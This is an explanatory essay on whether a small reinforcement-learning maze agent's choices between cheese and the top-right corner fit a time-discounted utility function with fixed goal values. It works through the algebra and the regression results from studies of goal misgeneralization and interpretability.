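# Can a trained agent's goals be described by a simple utility function with time discounting?

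## The trained maze agent and the question about its goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, for certain outcomes. A training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Researchers call the trained program an agent and often speak of its goals. For example, they might say that a mouse that reaches the cheese in every maze has the goal of getting cheese. If the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and somewhere else in others, anyone who describes it as having goals must also explain how it weighs one against the other.

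The simplest account gives each goal a value, reduces that value more the longer the goal takes to reach, and predicts that the agent will pursue the goal with the larger reduced value. There is enough data to test this account on one small neural network, which steers a cartoon mouse through mazes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the network for the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied its internal workings in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

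### Policy, reward, discount factor, utility function

A policy is the trained network's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each situation. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent acts as if to make the total as large as possible. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a future value once for each step of delay, so a goal worth V that is n steps away is worth γⁿ·V now.

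Suppose a mouse is in a straight corridor, with cheese three steps to the left and a corner six steps to the right. Its utility function gives the cheese 10 and the corner 12. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per step, the cheese has a discounted value of 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3 and the corner 12 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 6.4, so the mouse goes left. If γ is 0.999 and nothing else changes, the values are about 9.97 and 11.93, so it goes right.

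Reward is different from utility, though the two are easy to confuse. Reward is used to train the network, which runs without it afterwards. A utility function is an observer's description of what the finished policy does. The corridor environment may have rewarded only cheese, and an observer would have inferred the value of 12 for the corner from watching the mouse. Similarly, the discount factor γ can be either a setting in the training algorithm or the number that best fits the behaviour afterwards, and these can differ.

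### How the agent was made

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of sixteen simple video games with randomly generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen before. In Maze, one of the games, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled in and removes walls in random order, keeping any wall whose two sides are already connected. The maze therefore has no loops, and exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with extra wall around the smaller ones to fill the board. The mouse starts in the bottom left.

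In the original game the cheese can lie anywhere. For their main maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put it exactly in the top-right corner. They also trained variants in which the cheese lay at random within a square region in that corner. Mini and colleagues count fifteen such networks, with regions from 1×1 to 15×15. The agent discussed here is the 5×5 variant, which they used for most of their work. Throughout its training, the cheese lay on some free square of the top-right 5×5 region. Reaching it gave a reward of +10 and ended the episode, meaning one run through one maze.

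The network is convolutional, meaning it passes the same small filters over every part of an image and combines the results layer by layer. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters. Its input is a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the whole board, so each square of the 25×25 grid is roughly two and a half pixels wide. It outputs a probability for each of five actions (up, down, left, right, do nothing). It has no memory, so the same picture always yields the same probabilities, however the mouse got there.

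Neither a lack of memory nor hidden information easily explains odd behaviour by the agent. Cobbe and colleagues found that networks without memory do about as well on the standard Procgen games as networks with it. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out that the image shows the full layout and the goal at every step, so the agent can always see where the cheese is. The network may still not make good use of the image.

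Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. It used Proximal Policy Optimization, which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than a continually updated prediction and less likely if they turned out worse. The algorithm also adds a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The trained policy is therefore probabilistic, so the mouse may end up in different places on two runs of the same maze.

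The training discount factor was 0.999. Langosco and colleagues list it in their table of settings, and it matches the default that Cobbe and colleagues used. The table has no entry for a time limit. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* gives 500 steps for Procgen's Maze, a limit that presumably applied here too. Together these numbers make for a patient training signal. Cheese after 20 steps counts for 9.80 of the original 10, cheese after 100 steps for 9.05, and cheese on the very last permitted step still for 6.06. (The 10 itself means little, since training rescaled the rewards.)

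### What happened when the cheese moved

In the test, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The agent trained with cheese only in the exact corner ignored the cheese and ran to the corner. Agents trained with cheese placed across a larger region did better, but Langosco and colleagues found that they still used location as a proxy for cheese until the region was quite large.

The 5×5 agent falls in between. Mini and colleagues show it in four mazes with the cheese outside the old region. In two, it passes the cheese and heads for the top-right corner, and in the other two it goes to the cheese. Over about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, it reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. In some mazes it reaches neither and settles well short of the corner, so "going to the corner" describes a tendency and slightly overstates it.

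The agent ended up with two destinations because the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region during training. If the cheese had always been in the corner square, a policy that only ran to the corner would have collected every reward. With the larger region, the mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. Training therefore reinforced both travelling to the top right from far away and turning towards the cheese at close range. The two destinations could never be far apart in a large training maze, but they can be in a test maze with the cheese at the bottom.

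Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that training was supposed to teach. They contrast this with a failure of capability, where the agent stops doing anything sensible and, for example, moves at random. Both kinds of failure earn little reward.

Their formal definition turns this into a comparison between two explanations of a path τ through the environment. One treats the system as an agent with some reward function R, the other as a device d, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any goal:

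p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The η terms are prior probabilities, the weight each reward function or device gets before the path is observed. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its paths.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20×20 grid. To imitate a policy that keeps going to the goal's old location, they drew starting squares at random and took the shortest path from each to that location. The formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced these paths. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, the probability fell to 0.07. The calculation was feasible because they allowed only very simple reward functions, each paying 1 at a single goal and 0 everywhere else, and they concede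 that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments. They treated the maze agents less formally, naming the corner as a plausible goal and accepting that other goals might fit the behaviour too.

That showed that goals can misgeneralize, but we can learn little from it about an agent with two destinations, because a reward function with one target doesn't specify how to weigh one target against another.

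### Where the paths part

Many mazes are no use for studying the trade-off, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner and the mouse runs into it whatever it is heading for. The informative mazes have a decision square, the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. Without loops there can be at most one. Here is a small example, with M for the mouse's starting square, D for the decision square, C for the cheese, T for the top-right corner and # for wall:

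```
.  .  .  .  .  .  T
.  #  .  #  .  #  .
.  #  .  #  .  #  .
.  #  #  #  #  #  .
D  .  .  .  .  #  .
.  #  #  #  .  #  .
M  #  C  .  .  #  .
```

The mouse has to walk up to D. From there, one path continues up along the left edge and then across the top to T. The other turns right and goes down a hooked corridor to C, which is outside the 5×5 region where the cheese could be in training.

Step distance is the number of legal moves between two squares. From D, it is 10 to the corner (four up, six right) and 8 to the cheese (four right, two down, two left). Straight-line distance is the Euclidean distance, which ignores walls. From D to the cheese, it is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 squares, much less than the step distance because the corridor doubles back.

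If the cheese moves two squares to the right, to the bend in the corridor, its step distance from D drops from 8 to 6, but its straight-line distance from D rises from 2.8 to about 4.5. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner also drops, from 7.2 to 6.3. Mazes seldom differ in only one of these distances, so it is hard to tell which one the agent responds to.

### The question

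Peli Grietzer and Alexander Turner, two of the researchers who analyzed the network's internals, had the impression from recordings that the mouse was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was near the mouse or near the top right. In April 2023, they asked whether "a simple utility function with time-discounting" could explain such effects, and gave the example of a cheese goal and a corner goal, each with a fixed value.

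In the discounted fixed-value model, each goal has one value, the same in every maze, and only the steps needed to reach the goal reduce that value. The model leaves out straight-line distance, so testing it means checking whether the agent's choices depend on anything besides steps. Grietzer and Turner doubted that the model would pass. They leaned towards shard theory, in which several learned parts of the network steer the agent towards different goals, with a strength that depends on the context. They took it as clear that no reasonable utility function would describe this agent exactly, and asked which description comes closest.

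It is tempting to think that the earlier findings already answer this. They don't.

The agent did not learn the goal its designers intended, or at best learned it only partly. This goal misgeneralization does not show whether a simple utility function with time discounting can describe the goals it did learn. A mouse that values cheese at exactly 10 and the corner at exactly 12 in every maze has misgeneralized, and so has a mouse with no stable values.

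The agent comes close to maximizing its training reward in mazes like those it trained on. It does not when the cheese is elsewhere, since walking to an empty corner gets no reward. It could still be maximizing something else, and the discounted fixed-value model is one proposal for what that might be.

Although training discounted the reward by the number of steps, the finished agent does not necessarily care only about steps. The cheese was always near the top right of the maze during training, so training never rewarded the mouse for choosing well between an empty corner and a distant piece of cheese. The training objective therefore does not determine how the agent makes that choice.

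## What a discounted utility function with fixed goal values predicts

The discounted fixed-value model is simple enough that its predictions follow from a little algebra. V_c and V_k are the fixed values of the cheese and the corner, and the maze layout determines d_c and d_k, the step distances from the decision square to each. The derivations below are original unless a source is cited.

### The choice rule

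At the decision square, the cheese is worth γ^(d_c)·V_c and the corner γ^(d_k)·V_k. The mouse takes the cheese when

γ^(d_c)·V_c > γ^(d_k)·V_k

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln V_c − d_c·ln(1/γ) > ln V_k − d_k·ln(1/γ)

For any γ below 1, ln(1/γ) is positive, so we can divide by it without reversing the inequality:

d_c − d_k < ln(V_c/V_k) / ln(1/γ)

The left side is how many more steps it takes to reach the cheese than the corner. The right side is a threshold that is the same in every maze. If the cheese and the corner have equal value, the threshold is zero and the mouse goes to whichever is nearer. If the cheese is worth less than the corner, the threshold is negative, and the cheese has to be at least that many steps closer for the mouse to choose it.

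In the small example maze, the cheese was 8 steps from the decision square and the corner was 10, a difference of −2. With values of 10 for the cheese and 12 for the corner and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about −1.7, so the mouse takes the cheese by a small margin. If the corridor to the cheese were two steps longer, the mouse would go to the corner.

Nothing else about the maze enters the rule. Mini and colleagues, in their first write-up of the network, called this the naive guess: a classic reinforcement learning agent that responds only to path distance. Without noise, the model is also very rigid, because a single number sorts all mazes. The mouse goes to the cheese in every maze below the threshold and to the corner in every maze above it. (The choices reveal only the threshold, and many combinations of values and γ produce the same one.)

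A mouse with fixed goal values would make the same choice at the start of the maze as at the decision square. When the mouse is s steps short of that square, both discounted values shrink by the same factor γ^s, which cancels when we compare them. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) makes the general point that, under standard discounting, the relative importance of two future rewards stays the same as the agent approaches them.

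Economists study the same structure when they model choices between dated rewards, each of which is a prize paired with a delay. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) also takes logarithms to make the model linear. It relies on the stationarity axiom, which says that adding the same delay to both prizes never changes the choice. Under this axiom, the discount curve must be exponential (γ^t). The paper's main result for dated rewards is that a curve that only slightly violates stationarity must lie close to an exponential one. A mouse that slightly violated stationarity would therefore not need a wholly different theory of discounting.

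### How patience changes the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on γ. This table gives it in steps for three ratios of cheese value to corner value:

| V_c/V_k | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 95 |
| 1.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Suppose the cheese is worth twice as much as the corner. At γ = 0.9, the mouse accepts up to 6 extra steps to reach it. At γ = 0.999, it accepts up to 692 extra steps, but the board has only 625 squares, including walls. The mouse would therefore take the cheese in every maze the generator can produce, however far away it is.

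Under this model, distance affects a patient mouse's choice only if it values the cheese and the corner nearly equally. At γ = 0.999, being 20 steps closer makes up for a value about 2% lower, and being 100 steps closer for a value about 10% lower. If the trained agent inherited the training discount factor of 0.999, and its choices clearly depend on the number of steps, then its values for the cheese and the corner must agree within a few percent. Training gave no obvious reason for them to be so close, since it never rewarded the corner separately. A lower γ would allow a larger gap between the values, but we would then have to explain why training with γ = 0.999 produced a less patient mouse.

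### Adding noise to the choice

The trained policy is probabilistic, so the model also needs a rule that turns discounted values into probabilities. A convenient one makes the odds of choosing the cheese equal to the ratio of the two discounted values, raised to a power β:

P(cheese)/P(corner) = [γ^(d_c)·V_c / (γ^(d_k)·V_k)]^β

The parameter β sets how strongly the mouse responds to differences in value. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better goal more often. In the example maze, with values of 10 and 12 and γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 4.30 and 4.18. The mouse takes the cheese 51% of the time at β = 1 and 64% of the time at β = 20.

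The logarithm of the odds is

ln odds = β·ln(V_c/V_k) − β·ln(1/γ)·d_c + β·ln(1/γ)·d_k

Logistic regression fits this form, estimating the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of measured features. The weights are called coefficients. A regression on d_c and d_k should therefore find coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, negative for the distance to the cheese and positive for the distance to the corner. Any other feature of the maze should get a coefficient of zero once these two are included.

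The step distance between the cheese and the corner may look like a third feature, but it isn't one. The mazes have no loops, so the only path from the cheese to the corner leads back through the decision square, and its length is exactly d_c + d_k. (In the example, that is 18.) If a regression includes this distance instead of d_k, the prediction changes form. Since d_k equals the cheese-to-corner distance minus d_c, the log-odds become

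ln odds = β·ln(V_c/V_k) − 2β·ln(1/γ)·d_c + β·ln(1/γ)·(d_c + d_k)

The model now predicts a positive coefficient for the number of steps between the cheese and the corner, half the size of the negative coefficient for d_c. In the model, cheese farther from the corner is more attractive because, with d_c fixed, a longer path from the cheese to the corner means that the corner is farther from the mouse.

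In a single-feature regression, the coefficient on the same distance could have either sign, because the distance contains both d_c and d_k. A larger d_c makes the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, and a larger d_k makes it more likely. If d_c and d_k are uncorrelated across mazes, whichever varies more will determine the sign. A single-feature regression is therefore a poor test of the model, as is any regression that omits the distance to the corner.

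The model makes no firm prediction about how often the mouse takes the cheese overall. Suppose γ is 0.999, the cheese is worth twice the corner, and β is 1.3. The mouse would then take the cheese about 71% of the time, close to the real agent's rate, but step distance would barely affect its choices. Testing the model therefore requires looking at how the choices change from maze to maze.

#### How much depends on the form of the noise

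The equal and opposite coefficients depend on the noise following the logarithm of the discounted values. Another common assumption is Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe it as one of the most common models of how behaviour depends on reward. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the discounted value that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally. For the mouse at the fork, ignoring a constant factor, the log-odds are

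ln odds = β·[γ^(d_c)·V_c − γ^(d_k)·V_k]

More steps to the cheese still lower these odds, and more steps to the corner still raise them. But the two effects are now equal in size only where the two discounted values are equal. Adding ten steps to both paths shrinks both values and moves the odds towards 50:50, whereas in the logarithmic version it leaves the odds unchanged.

The Boltzmann version can also make a less patient agent less likely to choose the nearer reward. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) examines a similar problem in decisions under risk, where a more risk-averse agent should choose the safer option more often, but standard models of this type can violate this. Suppose β = 1 and the corridor has cheese worth 10 three steps away and a corner worth 12 six steps away. A mouse with γ = 0.5 takes the cheese 74% of the time. A much less patient mouse, with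 γ = 0.1, should favour the cheese even more strongly, but takes it only 50.2% of the time, because both discounted values are now close to zero and the choice is almost random.

So the model predicts the signs of the two coefficients more reliably than their sizes. If a regression found −0.6 for the distance to the cheese and +0.4 for the distance to the corner, the model could still fit with a different form of noise. A negative coefficient for the distance to the corner would contradict the model, provided that the regression properly accounts for the distance to the cheese.

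#### Slips along the way

Noise also affects the mouse after it has chosen. Grietzer and Turner point out that reaching the cheese takes a chain of correct random moves, which is longer for a longer path. Suppose the mouse goes wrong on 1% of its steps and never recovers. Its chance of completing a path of d_c steps is 0.99^(d_c), or about 82% for 20 steps. This has the same form as discounting with γ = 0.99, so a mouse that didn't discount would seem to if we only counted how often it reached the cheese.

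The real mouse can correct many of its slips, so the effect should be weaker than this, but it still tends to inflate the coefficient for d_c relative to the one for d_k. A cleaner measurement is the probability that the policy gives, at the decision square, to the first move towards the cheese. Grietzer and Turner used this measurement when they edited mazes by hand.

### If the mouse can visit both goals

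So far, we have assumed that the mouse chooses one goal and gives up the other. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, but the agent might still act as if it could go to the corner afterwards. So we should check whether the predictions hold when both goals count toward its utility.

Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues (2019), in *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the general version of this problem, in which an agent collects many rewards in a maze and each reward counts once. They show that choosing the best order is a kind of travelling-salesman problem in which the agent maximizes the discounted total reward instead of minimizing the length of the tour. Finding the best order is computationally very hard when there are many rewards, but with two rewards there are only two orders to compare.

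If the mouse goes to the cheese first, it gets there after d_c steps, walks d_c steps back to the decision square, and then takes d_k steps to the corner. The total is

γ^(d_c)·V_c + γ^(2d_c + d_k)·V_k

Going to the corner first yields

γ^(d_k)·V_k + γ^(2d_k + d_c)·V_c

If we subtract one from the other and divide by γ^(d_c + d_k), the condition for going to the cheese first becomes

V_c·[γ^(−d_k) − γ^(d_k)] > V_k·[γ^(−d_c) − γ^(d_c)]

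Both brackets have the form γ^(−d) − γ^(d), which increases with d. Moving the cheese closer shrinks the right side, and moving the corner farther away enlarges the left side, so neither change can make a mouse that prefers the cheese switch to preferring the corner. The same holds under both forms of noise above, although the two coefficients may then differ in size.

The option of visiting both goals does change how a patient mouse behaves. When γ is close to 1, the bracket is approximately 2d·ln(1/γ), and the condition simplifies to

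V_c/d_c > V_k/d_k

The mouse goes first to the goal that offers more value per step. If the cheese is worth twice as much as the corner, the mouse goes to it first as long as it is less than twice as far away. In the example maze, with γ = 0.999, the mouse goes to the cheese first if it is worth more than about 80% of the corner's value. If the mouse could have only one of the two goals, that threshold would be 99.8%. Zahavy and colleagues describe the same behaviour for many rewards of equal value. Every order is equally good when γ is exactly 1, but the best order depends on the distances when γ is just below 1. If the real agent's choices turned out to depend strongly on step distance, this version of the model could explain that with γ = 0.999, without requiring the goals to have nearly equal values.

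A mouse that understood the actual rules would behave differently again. The empty corner doesn't end the episode, so it could visit the corner and then come back for the cheese, whereas going to the cheese first would forfeit the corner. It should take the cheese first only when

γ^(d_c)·V_c·[1 − γ^(2d_k)] > γ^(d_k)·V_k

Again, moving the cheese closer or the corner farther away can only favor going to the cheese first. But at γ = 0.999, the cheese in the example maze would have to be worth about fifty times as much as the corner for the mouse to go to the cheese first.

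The trained network could hardly make such a round trip. It has no memory, and the picture doesn't show that the mouse has visited the corner, so the network would act the same at every square on the way back as on the way out. Zahavy and colleagues avoid this problem by including the list of rewards already collected in what the agent observes. For the maze network, a utility function that counts both goals could at most describe which way the mouse turns at the fork, not a completed round trip.

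### Patterns that would refute the model

Each of the following patterns would contradict the discounted fixed-value model, whatever values and discount factor we choose:

1. Straight-line distance matters when both step distances are fixed. A corridor of 8 steps ends 8 squares from the decision square if it is straight, but only 2.8 squares away if it doubles back as in the example maze. If d_k is also the same, the mouse should take the cheese equally often in both cases. Grietzer and Turner illustrate this with a pair of mazes, and argue that an effect of straight-line distance that cannot be reduced to steps seems to rule out such simple utility functions.

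2. A farther corner makes the cheese less attractive when d_c is fixed. Under the model, extra steps to the corner can only help the cheese, although the effect may be too small to see if the mouse is very patient. A commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues reasoned in the same way: the more effort it takes to reach the top right, the more likely the mouse should be to go for the cheese. The researchers themselves had expected the opposite from shard theory. They thought that a fork far from the corner would resemble the training situations less and therefore call up less cheese-seeking.

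3. The position of the cheese matters beyond d_c and d_k. Imagine two mazes that both have the cheese 8 steps and the corner 10 steps from the fork. In one, the cheese lies towards the top right of the board, and in the other it lies near the bottom. The model predicts the same choice in both, since cheese has one value wherever it is.

4. The mouse turns back on the branch to the cheese after starting along it. Each step along this branch brings the cheese one step closer and puts the corner one step farther away, so the ratio of the discounted values shifts in favour of the cheese by a factor of 1/γ². In the example maze at γ = 0.9, the cheese leads by 3% at the fork and by 94% three steps later. A mouse that preferred the cheese at the fork has even more reason to continue.

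Whether the agent turns back is a test of dynamic consistency, which means keeping the same ranking of goals as it moves and time passes, unless it gets new information. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspected that the agent lacks this consistency and that its priorities change with its location in the maze. They note that statistics from decision squares alone cannot settle the question, because they cover only one moment in each maze. A plot of the action probabilities at every free square can show whether the policy favours heading for the cheese at the fork but turning back a few squares later. A mouse with such a policy and no memory would go back and forth until a chance run of moves took it out of that stretch of the maze.

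#### Why noise is not enough

Random choice makes the mouse less predictable, but its choices still depend only on d_c and d_k. If two large groups of mazes have the same d_c and d_k, but one has hooked corridors and the other has straight ones, the model predicts that the mouse is equally likely to make its first move towards the cheese in both groups. The observed frequencies will differ a little by chance, but the gap shrinks as the number of mazes grows. With 500 mazes in each group and a true rate of 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a 10-point gap, and even less likely if the gap reappeared in a new set of mazes.

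For the same reason, noise cannot reverse the effect of the corner's distance. Both forms of noise described above change the strength of a preference but not its direction.

A single instance of turning back is weak evidence against the model, because a mouse that prefers the corner may enter the cheese branch by chance and then correct itself. Zahavy and colleagues show that when every move has a certain outcome, an optimal agent that has set out for a reward keeps going until it reaches it, but that chance disturbances can make it sensible to change targets. Turning back counts against the model only if the policy makes the mouse more likely to choose the cheese than the corner at the fork, and then more likely to go back than to go on once it is on the cheese branch.

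Noise could produce a false result if it depended on the shape of the maze. The network works from a coarse picture, so it might misjudge the length of a winding corridor more often than that of a straight one. Straight-line distance could then affect the choice even if both goals had fixed values. But that would be a systematic error in measuring distance rather than noise alone, and explaining it would require an additional theory of how the network misjudges steps.

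#### Why another discount curve does not help

We might hope to save the model by replacing γ^t with some other curve. Let f(t) be any function of the delay alone. The mouse takes the cheese when

f(d_c)·V_c > f(d_k)·V_k

This condition includes neither straight-line distance nor the position of the cheese. If either affects the agent's choice while d_c and d_k are fixed, no f can explain it. If f never increases with delay, a farther corner also cannot make the cheese less attractive.

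A non-exponential discount curve seems more likely to explain why a mouse turns back. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) credits the economist Robert Strotz with the result that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind, if the agent applies the same curve afresh at every moment. Skalse and Abate state the same result for agents that act in discrete steps. With any other curve, an agent may abandon its own plan as time passes.

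In these mazes, however, non-exponential discounting would not make the mouse turn back. It can reverse a preference as both rewards get closer in time, but both get closer only before the fork, where the route to either goal is the same. For example, hyperbolic discounting here divides a value by 1 + t, where t is the delay in steps. A mouse in the example maze that values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 12 would then prefer the corner at its starting square and the cheese at the fork two steps later. Once the mouse is on the branch to the cheese, each step reduces its distance to the cheese (d_c) and increases its distance to the corner (d_k). Under any curve that declines with delay, this strengthens its preference for the cheese.

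## What statistics over thousands of mazes show

To find out which distances the agent responds to, Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once through each of 10,000 random mazes and recorded whether it reached the cheese. They discarded every maze without a decision square. According to the paper, they also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where it was placed during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. Every other outcome counts as a failure, whether the mouse ran to the corner or stopped short of it.

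They then used logistic regression to predict the outcome from distances in the maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) use the simplest version on other maze agents. They give each object a single score, and the probability of choosing object A over object B is σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting. Those scores leave out distance, which should average out over the 100 runs for each pair. We want to know how distance affects whether the agent reaches the cheese or the corner, so that regression needs a term for each distance.

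The team fitted each regression on 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, then repeated this with new random splits. The regression predicts "cheese" when it gives the cheese a probability above 50%. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, so a useful regression has to be more accurate than that.

### One distance at a time

The team tried eleven features. Ten are the step distance and the straight-line distance between each of five pairs of places, and the eleventh is the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the game grid. In this table, "region" means the top-right 5×5 region.

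| Single feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to region | 77.5% |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
| Steps, cheese to region | 73.5% |
| Steps, cheese to corner | 73.2% |
| Always guessing "cheese" | 71.4% |
| Cheese to bottom left of the grid | 71.3% |
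| Straight-line distance, decision square to corner | 71.2% |
| Steps, decision square to corner | 70.9% |
| Steps, decision square to region | 70.8% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to region | 70.8% |

The six features that beat the baseline are all distances with negative coefficients, so the mouse reaches the cheese less often when any of them is longer.

In the discounted fixed-value model, only two of the eleven features should matter: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese (d_c) and to the corner (d_k). In the table, d_c ranks fourth, and d_k predicts less accurately than a constant guess. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a feature can have a large effect without improving accuracy. Suppose a feature splits the mazes into two equal halves, and the mouse reaches the cheese in 83% of one half and 60% of the other. The best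 guess is "cheese" in both halves, so accuracy stays at about 71.5%, the same as if the feature were ignored. The distance to the corner could therefore affect where the mouse goes despite its low accuracy in the table.

Mazes vary in size, so their top-right corners lie at different places on the board. The distance to the actual corner helps predict the mouse's behaviour more than almost anything else, but the eleventh feature, the cheese's distance from the bottom left, doesn't help by itself. This is a small clue that the mouse doesn't simply prefer cheese towards the upper right of the picture, since the eleventh feature should then help too.

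### Three distances together

Mini and colleagues based their main result on three features, chosen because their effects were the most stable across regressions:

log-odds of cheese = 1.355
 − 1.405 · (straight-line distance, cheese to corner)
 − 0.577 · (steps, decision square to cheese)
 − 0.516 · (straight-line distance, decision square to cheese)

The team presumably rescaled each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as is common for this kind of regression. These coefficients can't be log-odds per square, because cheese ten squares from the corner would then have log-odds below −12, and the mouse would almost never reach it. If the features were rescaled, the mouse has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze with average distances. That chance drops from 79% to 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, to 69% if the number of steps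 to the cheese is one standard deviation higher, or to 70% if the straight-line distance to the cheese is one standard deviation greater.

The three features predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, with about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the policy is probabilistic and the team ran each maze only once. If the mouse has a 70% chance of reaching the cheese in some maze, even someone who knew that exact probability would guess wrong 30% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy how much of the mouse's decision rule the regression has captured.

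The team also removed one feature at a time:

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight-line distance, cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps, decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 points. Removing either of the two distances from the decision square to the cheese barely lowers it, because the remaining one can supply most of what the two add together. Together they add about 5 points to the 77.3% accuracy of the distance from the cheese to the corner alone, so the small drop from removing one doesn't show that the mouse hardly cares how far away the cheese is.

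### Why the two distances to the cheese are hard to separate

Cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line. Over the mazes with decision squares, the correlation between the two distances from the decision square to the cheese is .886, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. When two features are this strongly correlated, a problem called multicollinearity, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with hardly any loss of fit, so the separate coefficients become unreliable. A commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues warned that even the coefficients' signs could be misleading.

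The variance inflation factor measures how serious the problem is. To compute it for a feature, we predict that feature from the others and call the share of its variance that they explain R². The factor is

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

and it gives the amount by which the overlap multiplies the variance of the feature's coefficient. For two features with a correlation of .886, R² is about 0.785 and the factor is about 4.65. This nearly matches the values of 4.64 and 4.66 that Grietzer and Turner calculated for the two cheese distances in the three-feature regression. The team treated anything above 4 as a warning. The standard errors of these two coefficients are a little more than twice what they would be without the overlap.

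The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has a variance inflation factor of only 1.05. The other two features explain about 5% of its variance, so the regression can easily separate its effect from theirs.

The overlap becomes much worse when all six successful features are in one regression. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the 5×5 region are almost the same measurement, and Mini and colleagues report variance inflation factors of about 108 for both. The corner distance gets a coefficient of −2.522 and the region distance gets +0.282. We shouldn't conclude from the positive coefficient that the mouse likes cheese that is far from the region.

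To see which coefficients they could trust, the team checked whether any changed sign when they ran the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits and fitted regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. In the paper, the coefficients of the three features in the main regression never changed sign in either check. But in Grietzer and Turner's earlier account, the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times across the random subsets.

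The 2,000 splits are also weaker evidence than 2,000 independent tests would be, because they all reuse the same 5,239 mazes. Any two training sets share about 80% of their mazes, so an accidental pattern in those mazes would turn up in nearly every split. Testing on new mazes and comparing with other networks are better checks, and the team tried both.

### How firm each effect is

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on thirteen of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15. They left out the 1×1 and 2×2 networks, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. The coefficients came out as follows:

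| Feature | Negative | Zero | Positive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to +0.150 |

Some coefficients are exactly zero because this type of regression penalizes large coefficients and drops features that add too little. Each network's regression used only about 550 mazes, so the coefficient sizes are rough. For the 5×5 network, this smaller regression gives −0.348 for steps to the cheese and −0.745 for straight-line distance. In the full regression, the coefficient for steps was larger in magnitude.

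#### Distance from the cheese to the corner

The negative effect of this distance is the best supported of the three effects. The distance is the strongest predictor in the main regression, overlaps little with the other two features, and has a negative effect in all thirteen networks. This effect is also the hardest to explain with the discounted fixed-value model.

The three-feature regression leaves out d_k. Under the model, this omission should push up the coefficient on the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, but the actual coefficient is −1.405. Any indirect effect would have to come through d_k, because the straight-line distance is nearly unrelated to d_c. Cheese that is farther from the corner in a straight line also tends to be more steps from it. Those steps equal d_c + d_k, and d_c hardly changes, so d_k tends to be larger. In the model, a larger d_k makes the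 cheese more attractive.

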